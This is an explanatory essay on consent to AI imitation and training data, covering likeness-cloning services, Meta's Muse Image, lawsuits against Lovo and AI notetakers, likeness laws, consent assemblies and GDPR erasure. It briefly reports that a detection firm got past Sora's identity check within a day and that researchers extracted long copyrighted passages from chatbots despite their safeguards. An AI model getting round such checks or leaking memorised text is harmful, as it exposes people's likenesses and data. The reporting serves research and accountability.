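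Most services need a person's photos or recordings to imitate that person, so one click often gives permission for both the use of the files and the imitation. But imitation carries its own risk, because a generated video can convince a woman's employer that she said something she never said. The person who chooses the words is often another customer she has never met.

### How a service checks whose face it has

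Anyone can upload somebody else's picture, so a service that sells likenesses needs some way of checking who is asking. OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in autumn 2025, had a feature called cameos that let people scan their faces, generate realistic videos of themselves and make the likeness available to others, according to iAfrica. It worked roughly like this:

1. The user recorded a short video with sound inside the app, instead of uploading an old clip.
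2. The app showed her some numbers to read aloud and asked her to turn her head. Old interviews rarely contain the right numbers in the right order, and a printed photo cannot turn.
3. The software used the recording to check that a live person was present and to build the likeness.
4. She chose who could use it: only herself, people she approved, people who followed her and whom she followed back, or everyone.
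5. She could see every video that included her, even other people's drafts, and could delete them or withdraw permission.

At launch, users of OpenAI's cameo feature could choose who used their likeness but not what those people could show it doing. OpenAI soon let users add written restrictions, such as keeping their cameo out of political videos.

ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, has two standards for consent. For a "professional" clone, the customer uploads at least half an hour of speech and then reads a sentence aloud from the screen, and software compares that recording with the uploads. An "instant" clone needs only a minute or two of audio, and the customer ticks a box to confirm that they have the right to use it. Ticking the box doesn't prove that they have this right, but it makes them responsible if they lied.

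Outsiders have found these checks weak. In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four, including those from ElevenLabs and Lovo, had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. That October, Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, said it had got past Sora's identity check within a day by impersonating well-known people. The result is believable, although the company profits from alarm about deepfakes. A spoken challenge works only while imitating someone live is hard, and generative AI keeps making that easier.

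Even a perfect identity check would have covered only cameos. People could still try to make deepfakes by describing someone in a prompt, without claiming to be that person. Ubergizmo (2026) reports that Sora quickly filled with deepfakes of celebrities, politicians and historical figures, although OpenAI's rules restricted likenesses of public figures without their consent.

OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after a legal challenge from a company called Cameo, and the feature ended when OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI set outside developers' access to end on 24 September. AP (2026) notes that the app had caused alarm in Hollywood, but OpenAI gave no reason for closing it, and downloads had been falling since November. ElevenLabs still offers both kinds of clone.

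### Three days of Muse Image

Sora required people to make a cameo before their likeness could be used. Meta had no such requirement for Muse Image, an image generator it launched in its Meta AI chatbot on 7 July 2026. One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and include that person's likeness in a generated picture, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026) explains that users needed only the username, and that the person was neither asked for permission nor alerted.

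Meta's AI image tool could use photos from public Instagram accounts by default. Meta excluded private accounts and users under 18, according to FOX 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026). To opt out, people had to switch off both "Posts" and "Reels" in the "Sharing and Reuse" menu. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) warned that Meta was still rolling out the switches, so some people might not see them yet. Opting out did not delete pictures that other users had already made.

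Criticism began almost at once, with Hollywood groups and privacy advocates demanding an opt-in (Ticong, 2026, *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*). Creative Artists Agency, which represents film stars, called the launch irresponsible, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA called the default "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment" (Proton, 2026). In Australia, the independent MP Allegra Spender said she was really worried and opted out.

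On 10 July Meta withdrew the feature. It said it had wanted to give people "control over whether their public content could be referenced", but accepted that the feature had "missed the mark", according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026). Some reports made it sound as though Meta had scrapped Muse Image altogether, but Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, make clear that it dropped only the use of public Instagram accounts. (The allegation that Meta trained Muse Image on users' photos is a separate matter, and withdrawing the feature does not answer it.)

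CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) points out that the technology was hardly new, and that anyone could already save a public photo and give it to another company's image generator. That would have been a better defence than the one Meta gave, but Meta also saved users the step of getting the picture, by fetching it from photos that people had given Meta to show to others. People who make an account public agree to be seen, but it is a large step to infer that they also agree to appear in any image a stranger asks for. Meta's claims about control are also hard to accept, since people can hardly control a feature they haven't been told about.

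Meta probably retreated quickly because famous Instagram users were affected as well as ordinary ones. An agency that represents film stars can put more pressure on the company than a teacher with 200 followers can.

### What two voice actors thought they were recording

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who took small jobs through the freelance site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. By their account, Lehrman's client told him that his recordings were for academic research only, and Sage's client told her that hers were test scripts for radio adverts that would stay inside the company. Lehrman earned $1,200 and Sage $400. The clients had used pseudonyms and worked for Lovo, which sells generated voices, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025). Lovo cloned the two actors' voices, named the clones "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", used them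 in its marketing and offered them to subscribers for commercial work. Lehrman found out in 2023, when he heard his voice on a podcast about what AI might do to the entertainment industry.

The actors brought 16 claims in New York. In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and violation of publicity rights to proceed (Loeb & Loeb, *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, 2025). He also allowed the claims under New York's consumer protection law and a copyright claim over Lovo's use of Sage's actual recordings.

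Copyright did little for the actors because it protects a particular recording, not the voice in it. Under American copyright law, anyone can make a new recording that imitates an old one, and a clone reading a new script is a new recording. The contract claim suited the problem much better because Lehrman and Sage had asked what the recordings were for and been told, so they could point to a limit that Lovo had allegedly broken. If they had uploaded their voices under a licence "for any purpose", like the one in xAI's terms, they would have had no such limit to cite.

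They filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss parts of the case. A hearing was due on 16 June 2026, but Lovo first filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells what a company owns to pay its creditors. Oetken paused the lawsuit on 28 May. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). That would be a small sum for a class action, and the two clones may be among the few things Lovo has to sell. The court has not decided whether Lovo broke the law.

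### An avatar that supported a coup

Unlike Lehrman and Sage, who say they never agreed to any clone, Mark Torres consented to one. Torres, a creative director in London, performed for Synthesia, whose customers type a script and receive a video of a lifelike presenter reading it. In early 2023 a video appeared online in which his avatar called for support for Ibrahim Traoré, who had recently taken power in Burkina Faso in a military coup. Torres first saw it in 2024, when the *Guardian* showed it to him. He said he had never felt so violated, and feared people would think he was involved in the coup. The newspaper also traced Connor Yeates, an actor whose avatar had appeared in propaganda too. He had licensed his likeness to Synthesia for three years for £4,000.

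Synthesia said it had strengthened its moderation since then. The two men were in a weaker legal position than Lehrman and Sage because they had agreed to let strangers write their lines and had been paid for it. They complained that they had expected corporate training films. Under the standard of broad consent, Torres knew that future scripts were unknown, but he also reasonably assumed some limits. He never saw the scripts, so he could not have approved them, and only Synthesia could enforce those limits.

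### The rights on offer

Someone with no contract needs a right that also binds strangers. In most American states this is the right of publicity, which lets people stop others from using their identity commercially without permission. It can cover imitation even when nobody copies a recording. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the singer Bette Midler after Ford's advertising agency, which she had turned down, hired one of her former backing singers to sound like her in a commercial. New York's version, on which Lehrman and Sage rely, requires written consent before anyone uses a person's picture or voice for advertising or trade. But publicity rights usually offer little help against a cruel video that somebody posts for fun.

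Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's publicity right to voices, including simulated ones. It can also make a company liable for offering a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's likenesses or voices without authorisation. That might cover a dedicated cloning site, but probably not a general chatbot that can also imitate people.

The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right to control digital replicas of their own voice and appearance. Those who produce or distribute an unauthorised replica would be liable (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (IPWatchdog, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026), and María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean have introduced a version in the House.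 The bill still needed votes in both chambers.

Denmark's planned law on digital imitations has been delayed repeatedly. In March 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) gave the end of that month as the expected start date, and in June the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) gave the date as 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October and hopes it will apply from the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill would forbid people to share realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without that person's consent. Cyprus adopted a similar right in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

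| Right | What it restricts | Room for parody | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| State publicity rights | Mostly commercial use of a person's identity | Courts weigh the right against free speech | In force in most states, with large differences |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Unauthorised use of a likeness or voice, and some tools for making them | Exempt as far as the US Constitution protects it | In force since July 2024 |
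| NO FAKES Act | Producing or distributing an unauthorised digital replica | Exemptions, which critics consider too weak | Approved in committee in June 2026 |
| Denmark's likeness law | Sharing realistic imitations without consent | Exempt, unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | Bill introduced in October 2026 |

If Muse Image had kept its tagging feature and a Danish woman's neighbour used it to make an embarrassing picture of her, the Danish bill would not help her until the neighbour shared the picture. She could then report it to the platform as illegal content. The draft was meant to provide a legal basis for such reports, using the removal procedures of the EU's Digital Services Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). This is probably the most useful part of the bill for ordinary people, who are unlikely to sue.

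Both bills treat a likeness as something close to property. European law has traditionally protected faces and voices through personality rights, which people cannot transfer. Denmark instead models its right on performers' rights in their recordings, a choice that *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) examines critically. A right that resembles copyright is easier to license, so it is also easier to sign away for £4,000 when money is short. The American bill would limit replica licences to ten years, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, which would restrict how long a bad deal could last.

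### Should consent depend on the use?

If anyone had asked him, Torres might have accepted an avatar for safety training and refused one for politics. One proposal is therefore to ask for consent separately for each kind of use, such as advertising, political messages, dubbing or sexual content. Parts of the entertainment industry already do something like this. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike requires producers to give a reasonably specific description of how they intend to use a digital replica. Since 2025, California law has also restricted contract terms that let a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

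This suits an actor with an agent much better than someone playing with an app on the bus. Six kinds of use, four possible audiences and three time limits would already produce 72 combinations:

$$6 \times 4 \times 3 = 72$$

Few chatbot users change even a single training setting, so few people would work through detailed consent settings, and the defaults would decide nearly everything. The sensible default is to allow only the use that the person asked for, and to ask again when somebody proposes a new one. This would not burden most people, but someone popular might receive hundreds of requests a week and start approving them unread.

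Somebody also has to judge whether a video falls into a forbidden category. If a user keeps her cameo out of political videos, for example, it is unclear whether a friend may make her complain about the bus service. A filter will sometimes misjudge such cases. For a service that lends out likenesses, wrongly refusing a video seems tolerable, because it only prevents a friend's joke, whereas wrongly approving one could get the user fired.

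The free speech objection is much stronger when a law lets everyone enforce this kind of control against anyone. A mayor could license flattering imitations and refuse mocking ones. Parody exemptions exist to prevent this, but they work only if someone applies them correctly, which can be awkward. Somebody turned a photo from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found it deeply intrusive, though she concedes that such a video may carry a satire label, and she wants the courts to draw the line. According to a parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, the Danish think tank Justitia objected to an earlier draft, arguing that "misinformation", which cancels the exemption, has no clear definition in Danish law.

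A platform will usually decide whether to remove a video long before a court rules on it, and its incentives favour removal. Ground News gives the maximum penalty under the American bill as $750,000. If a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that a video would bring that penalty, leaving it up has an expected cost of $7,500, far more than a single clip normally earns. Amy Bos of NetChoice calls this a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. NetChoice lobbies for technology companies that would rather not be liable, but the American Civil Liberties Union, which has no such interest, also opposes the bill. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, three Republican senators raised concerns about free speech before the vote, and a Democrat, Alex Padilla, raised concerns about the obligations on platforms. The record industry points out that 92% of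 consumers worry about deepfakes, but that is weak evidence that they would support this bill.

Consent to each specific use therefore belongs mainly in the agreement between a person and the service that holds her likeness. If Synthesia refuses to let Torres's avatar praise a dictator, everyone is still free to praise the dictator or make fun of Torres. A law that binds everybody needs to be narrower. It can reasonably forbid realistic imitations that deceive people or sell things, and it can protect a private woman on Instagram more firmly than a government minister, since the public has little need to satirize a private person.

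## Uploads that contain other people

A woman can let a service imitate her or train on her selfies, but she cannot consent to either on behalf of the friends beside her in a birthday photo. The same is true of a colleague on a call she records, or a sister whose divorce she describes to a chatbot. Under the GDPR, each of them would have to consent for themselves, and under BIPA only a legally authorised representative can sign a release for someone else.

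Providers usually rely on a clause in their terms in which users promise that they have all the permissions they need. The clause shifts the blame to the user if someone else in the upload complains, but that person is not a party to the contract, so the user cannot give permission on their behalf by agreeing to it. People rarely ask a sister's permission before pasting her message into a chatbot to work out what she meant, and a provider has little reason to believe that all its users do.

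### A group photo and the household exemption

If the woman asks a chatbot to brighten the birthday photo, she is using her friends' personal data, but the GDPR does not apply to her because it exempts individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, people would need a legal ground to keep a personal address book.

Courts read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about fellow parish workers, including a colleague's foot injury, on a public web page. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered a grandmother to remove pictures of her grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest, partly because it could not rule out that strangers could see them. Giving a photo to a chatbot is not publication in this sense, so the woman who uploaded one probably keeps the exemption unless she edits the photo for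 work or posts the result publicly.

The exemption does not cover the provider. Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the tools for people's household activities. The provider therefore needs its own legal ground for using each friend's data, and it cannot rely on a contract, because the friends are not parties to one. Even for the edit, it would normally have to rely on legitimate interest. That should be easy to defend, since brightening a picture hardly affects the people in it. Training is harder to justify for the friends than for the woman, because they have no relationship with the provider and the setting that controls training is in her account.

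The GDPR gives friends who appear in an upload rights, including a right to object. A company that obtains personal data from somebody else must normally inform the people concerned within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It also need not identify people just to notify them, which is sensible because providers would otherwise have to run face recognition on every photo to send privacy notices. But friends who aren't notified will probably never use their right to object.

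If a user tells a chatbot about their sister's illness, the GDPR, read literally, would require her explicit consent before the chatbot could suggest how to support her. Regulators do not appear to insist on this. The rule makes more sense for training, which does not benefit the sister. Her story is also harder to disguise than a face, which software can blur. If she is a chemistry teacher with a rare disease, people in her town may recognise her even after a filter has removed her name.

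### The colleague on the call

On 18 November 2025 Katelin Cruz attended an online meeting hosted by Western Illinois Dreamers, where another participant switched on Fireflies, an AI notetaker. According to Werman and Frawley's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed a month later in federal court in Illinois, the software recorded her, told her voice apart from the others and attributed statements to her in a transcript. Cruz had no Fireflies account. She alleges that the company took her voiceprint without the notice and written release that BIPA requires. Fireflies can announce that it has joined a meeting, but the complaint alleges that the announcement does not mention voiceprints.

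Cruz never accepted Fireflies' terms, and the proposed class leaves out everyone who did. This makes the class smaller but probably stronger, because companies often use accepted terms to send such claims to arbitration.

Her complaint is less convincing in its claim that labelling speakers "necessarily" involves making a template of each voice. Meeting platforms can supply each participant's audio separately with a name attached, and a notetaker that receives it this way could label the transcript without comparing voices. It would need to compare them if three people shared a microphone.

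Two Illinois participants who sued Zoom on 25 September 2026 have tried to show that its software compares voices. *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs recorded a meeting that used AI Companion, Zoom's transcription and summary tool. They gave the audio to Scribe, a developer tool that Zoom reportedly says runs on the same technology, along with short, unlabelled voice samples recorded separately. They say Scribe matched every sample to the right speaker by voice alone. That would help them in the California court where they filed, which is bound by the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Zellmer* that BIPA does not cover data that cannot identify anyone. However, they tested Scribe, not AI Companion, which may not use everything the shared technology can do.

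Guests without Zoom accounts allegedly saw only a pop-up notice that AI Companion was on, and Zoom left it to hosts to get consent. No court appears to have ruled yet in either the Fireflies case or the Zoom case.

### When a notetaker counts as an eavesdropper

Wiretap laws protect conversations even if nobody makes a voiceprint. US federal law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, while California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Much of the litigation over AI notetakers is about whether they count as the host's tool, like a tape recorder, or as an outsider listening in.

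Justin Brewer joined a Zoom meeting in February 2025 that Otter.ai's notetaker was transcribing. He did not know that Otter would store and use what he said, according to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*. Otter could warn participants by email before a meeting, but this feature was off by default. When Brewer and others sued, the company replied that it only provided a service for the host.

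In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai proceed under federal and Californian wiretap law and BIPA, but dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims, with permission to amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Otter could count as a third-party eavesdropper because it allegedly used conversations for its own purposes, including developing machine-learning models. On this reasoning, a notetaker that did not train on conversations or keep them for itself would be much more like the host's own tape recorder. The judge assumed the allegations were true, so she did not find that Otter had eavesdropped on anyone.

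Granola, which faces a similar suit filed in July 2026, is harder for other participants to notice. It captures audio directly from its customer's computer and sends no visible bot into the meeting, which the plaintiff says Granola advertises as a feature. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that Granola trains on anonymised meeting data by default under some subscriptions. Only the customer can opt out. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg considers Granola's position worse than Otter's because Otter at least sends a visible bot.

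Federal law requires only one party's consent to a recording, so Granola can argue that its customer's consent is enough. The plaintiff relies on an exception for recordings made to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, and argues that breaking California's privacy law is such a wrong. Granola could answer that the recording itself cannot count as the separate wrong. Otherwise, the federal one-party rule would mean little in any state that requires everyone's consent.

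Two other cases show what a notice might have to cover. A woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant was told that the call would be recorded. She is suing SoundHound, whose voice agent took the call, saying nobody told her that an AI company would receive her words and use them to improve its models. In July 2026 a court dismissed a suit over Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed. They also could not seek an injunction, because they could switch the features off, which someone whose emails are in another person's Gmail account cannot do. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

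### Bystanders and smart glasses

The lawsuit over Meta's smart glasses began in March 2026 as a complaint about advertising. Meta had described the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", and buyers said this hid that contractors reviewed footage to help train its AI. That argument does little to help people who were recorded but didn't buy the glasses and may never have seen the advert. On 31 August the plaintiffs added a proposed class of people whom wearers had recorded without their knowledge, according to *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026).

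The amended complaint argues that even bystanders who notice the glasses and agree to be recorded "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". This is persuasive, because a man who waves at a friend's camera agrees to be in the friend's video, but it would be odd to infer that he also agrees to let contractors overseas watch and label it. A light on the glasses shows that the camera is recording, but not where the footage will go.

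Meta denies the allegations. It told Hong that it may review data from Meta AI users to improve its products, as many other companies do, and that it filters the data to remove identifying information. The first part of that answer does not address bystanders, who are not the ones using Meta AI.

To sue, bystanders still have to find out that somebody filmed them, and some privacy claims also require a reasonable expectation of privacy. Several plaintiffs in the Otter case failed to meet that requirement, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). A guest whom the glasses filmed undressing in a friend's bedroom would have a much better claim than someone they filmed crossing a street. The bystander class was still only proposed in October, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*,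 and the court does not appear to have ruled on it.

In Europe the person wearing the glasses might also be responsible under data protection law. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that a man's home security camera fell outside the law's household exemption because it also filmed the street, and glasses worn in the street film almost nothing else.

### Children

A parent, unlike a friend, usually has legal authority to consent for a child. When a father uploads his daughter's picture for a cartoon portrait, his promise that he has permission may well be true. If he uploads a picture of her birthday party, his authority doesn't extend to the other children in it.

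SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objects that the child has not agreed to anything, and that nobody knows how companies or governments might use her picture in 10 or 15 years. Her lack of consent is not decisive, because parents regularly make more serious decisions for their children. But they are supposed to decide in the child's interest. She may enjoy a portrait, while training a company's next model has no obvious benefit for her, so a father has little reason to agree to it on her behalf.

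The main US rules come from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. It requires a parent's verifiable consent before a service collects personal information online from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows the child's age. COPPA applies only to information collected from children, so it does not cover the father's upload, though it would cover the same picture if his eight-year-old uploaded it herself to a drawing app for children.

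The FTC's amended COPPA rule, which most companies had to follow by April 2026, extends protection to face templates and voiceprints and forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. When it adopted the rule, the FTC said that a company needs a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's data to others for training AI.

The GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for a child under 16 only when the provider relies on consent, and countries can lower that age to 13. If the provider relies on legitimate interest instead, no fixed age applies, but the balancing test must give particular weight to children's interests.

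COPPA covers only children under 13, which leaves American teenagers with much less federal protection. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King and her colleagues infer that some large developers probably train on teenagers' chats. They also note that Anthropic required users to be 18 but did not verify their age. They object that children cannot legally consent to having their data used this way. That is too broad for Europe, where many teenagers can consent, but American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, so a 15-year-old's agreement is a weak basis for training.

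### Is individual consent the wrong instrument?

Suppose a provider needed the agreement of all five people in the birthday photo before training on it, and each independently had an 80% chance of saying yes. The chance that all five agreed would be

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If all five people in a photo had to agree, the provider would lose two-thirds of such photos even though most people approved. The real loss would be smaller because friends tend to think alike, but somebody would still have to find the stranger in the background. If only the woman had to agree, the provider could use every photo she uploaded, and the other four would have no say.

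Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, conclude that consent should sometimes be collective. They argue that companies often cannot ask everyone concerned, that properly informing each person is impractical, and that people share the harm when their data are connected. Genetic data clearly illustrate the last point, because a woman's DNA sample reveals information about her brother even if he refused to give one. Chats can be similar, since a person who never uses chatbots may still appear in someone else's conversations.

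This is a good argument against relying on individual consent alone, but it does not show that a group should consent instead. A provider could also leave other people out of its training data, for example by blurring faces. That would work acceptably for holiday photos, but diaries would lose most of their contents.

### A consent assembly on uploaded photos

Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland used for same-sex marriage and abortion. In one of their scenarios, a start-up offers to pay several platforms for their users' uploaded images so that it can train a generative model. The users once agreed to "sharing data with third parties". The assembly would run roughly as follows:

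1. The platforms ask for a decision, and the national data protection authority organises the assembly.
2. The authority surveys several thousand people and draws members by lot, both from those who have uploaded photos to the platforms and from those who haven't, since either may appear in the pictures.
3. Members question the start-up, the platforms, and independent lawyers and engineers.
4. They discuss the request with a neutral facilitator, and can accept it, accept it with conditions or refuse.
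5. A recommendation goes forward only if at least 75% of members support it. A new assembly meets if the technology or the law changes.

The imagined assembly refuses because users could not have foreseen generative AI when they agreed. Kyi and colleagues invented this result to illustrate the procedure, so it is not evidence of what a real assembly would decide.

The best argument for letting a randomly chosen group decide is that a company relying on legitimate interest already decides for people without asking them. The group would have studied the question for several days and would have less reason to favour the company.

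Nobody would have chosen the members of an assembly. This weakens Kyi and colleagues' comparison with elections and trade unions, since voters choose their representatives and workers generally choose to join a union. An assembly's decision would not count as consent under the GDPR today, and Kyi and colleagues concede that it may not be specific enough. They suggest that assemblies could set defaults for individuals to change, or that lawmakers could one day make assembly decisions a separate legal ground.

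Chance can also affect a panel's decision. If 70% of the public would approve a request after the same discussions, a random panel of 100 would reach 75% approval about one time in six. A refused company can return with an updated proposal. If the changes were only cosmetic, three attempts would give it about a 40% chance of success. Balancing the panel by age, sex and attitudes to privacy would reduce the effect of chance but not remove it.

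**Time and money.** A large citizens' assembly has about 100 members and meets for around 20 days. That adds up to 2,000 days of members' time, plus the cost of staff and experts. This might be reasonable for a decision about millions of people's photos, but not for every new feature. Kyi and colleagues therefore propose holding assemblies on purposes rather than on individual companies, and they suggest meeting online, perhaps with an AI moderator. Small panels of 15 people can finish in a day or two, but chance affects them more.

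Up to a quarter of an assembly's members could be outvoted. Kyi and colleagues propose letting individuals opt out and holding separate assemblies for groups with particular reasons to worry, which in the photo scenario are women and racialised people. But a woman who opts out can still appear in a friend's picture, and the provider would have to recognise her face to honour her choice.

Separate assemblies create a similar problem. If the women's assembly refused and the general assembly agreed, the provider would have to guess the sex of everyone in every wedding photo to know which decision applied. It could follow the stricter decision for all photos, but then one group could veto training on everyone's photos.

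## Withdrawal and erasure: what can be taken back from a trained model

A person whose photo was used in training may later want it removed, whether she agreed to the training, missed the opt-out or appeared in a friend's picture. If the woman with the ten selfies writes "delete my data" to a provider, she could be asking it to delete the stored photos, leave them out of future training, remove their influence from a model it has already trained, or recall pictures the model has made of her. The provider can delete a file in seconds, but nobody has a cheap and reliable way to remove one person's influence from a large model.

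### Four requests and the rights behind them

A user can keep her photos out of new training by withdrawing her consent under Article 7(3) of the GDPR or, if the provider relied on legitimate interest, by objecting successfully under Article 21. To have anything deleted, she has to use the right to erasure in Article 17. This right applies if, for example, she has withdrawn consent and the provider has no other legal ground, her objection has succeeded, or the provider used the photos unlawfully.

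| What she wants | GDPR right | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored photos | Article 17 | Backups, legal duties to keep data, and copies that the provider can no longer link to her |
| Leave them out of future training | Article 7(3) or Article 21 | Under Article 21 the provider can refuse if it has compelling grounds |
| Remove their influence from a trained model | Article 17, if the model contains personal data about her | Finding the data in the model, and the cost of removing them |
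| Recall pictures already made | Article 17, against a company that holds a copy | Copies on other people's phones |

According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, people's rights over their personal data cover training datasets and any model that is not anonymous. But a provider that no longer needs to know whose data it holds does not have to keep names just to answer requests. If it strips account names from a user's photos before training, it protects her privacy but makes the photos harder to find if she later wants them deleted. She can help the provider find them by sending them again, and it may use those copies only to handle her request.

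CNIL accepts that a company may discard the details it would need to honour a withdrawal of consent, as long as people knew this when they agreed. A provider that wants to rely on this should tell users, before they upload their photos, that they cannot take them back later.

Pictures the model has already made are a separate problem. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases personal data to tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A stranger who has saved a generated picture for private amusement is probably outside the GDPR. The United States has a narrower remedy, the Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has required platforms to remove intimate images, including generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

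California's main privacy law, the CCPA, gives residents a right to delete personal information that a business has collected from them, including uploads. Since January 2025, the statute has recognised that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. A Californian can therefore cite the statute itself to argue that a model holds her data, whereas a European has to rely on how regulators interpret a general definition. The amendment does not specify how a company should delete data from a model. The CCPA also has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 21. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* lists a right to opt out of the sale and sharing of personal information, but this does not clearly cover a company that trains its own model. The law also exempts many small businesses, which might include a headshot app.

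### Why a model remembers some items

Most of what a model learns from a selfie, such as how light falls on a nose, it could have learned from thousands of other pictures. An item leaves a trace of its own when the model could not have predicted it from anything else. Researchers express this as a difference:

$$\text{mem}(x) = P(x \mid \text{trained with } x) - P(x \mid \text{trained without } x)$$

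Here *P* is the probability that the model reproduces item *x*. Suppose a diary contains the lines "I slept badly again" and "Aunt Vera hides the spare key under the blue frog". A model could complete the first line about equally well whether or not it had trained on the diary, so the difference is close to zero. It could hardly complete the second without that training.

Repetition also increases memorisation, because training adjusts the model's parameters in much the same way each time an item appears. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that language models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in their training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Someone who pastes the same paragraph about her divorce into twenty chats runs a greater risk that the model will reproduce it than someone who pastes it once, unless the provider removes duplicates.

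King and Saade add that models are more likely to memorise data used late in training, when developers fine-tune them. Developers often fine-tune models on conversations, as OpenAI did with its customers' prompts for InstructGPT. A model may therefore be more likely to memorise a chat than an equally unusual sentence scraped from the web and used at the start of training.

Still, a general model can store only a tiny part of its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for larger models, one with eight billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a model of that size on some 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, so the model could have stored less than one ten-thousandth of it. Most people's uploads must therefore leave almost nothing that anyone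 could recover.

A model tuned on one person's photos is very different from one trained on millions of photos, because it learns from only a handful of pictures and is meant to reproduce the person in them. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on smaller and larger sets of celebrity faces. The time a model needed to produce good new faces stayed about the same, but the time before it began to copy its training pictures grew in proportion to the number of pictures. A developer training on millions of photos can therefore stop long before copying begins, but someone training on ten selfies has very little time to do so. Erasing a personal model, however, mostly just requires deleting its file.

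### What researchers have got out of models

Memorisation became a privacy issue in 2021, when Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 selected outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and confirmed that 604 of them repeated training text word for word. Of those, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details. Some of the text came from a single document, so text can be at risk even if it appears in only one place online.

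Recent tests have mostly used books, because researchers can compare the output with the original. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. In January 2026 Ahmed and colleagues reported similar tests on commercial chatbots, whose developers add safeguards against copying. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the text even though the researchers did not try to bypass their safeguards.

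These results show that a language model can contain long texts and that safeguards do not reliably stop it from reproducing them, but they don't measure how likely a model is to repeat someone's diary. Thousands of web pages quote Harry Potter, while a diary is probably quoted about as rarely as *Sandman Slim*, or far less. Outsiders can't measure the risk for private uploads in the same way, because they don't have the uploads to compare with the output. The diarist does, and CNIL suggests that people use their copy of the data to check whether a model will complete it.

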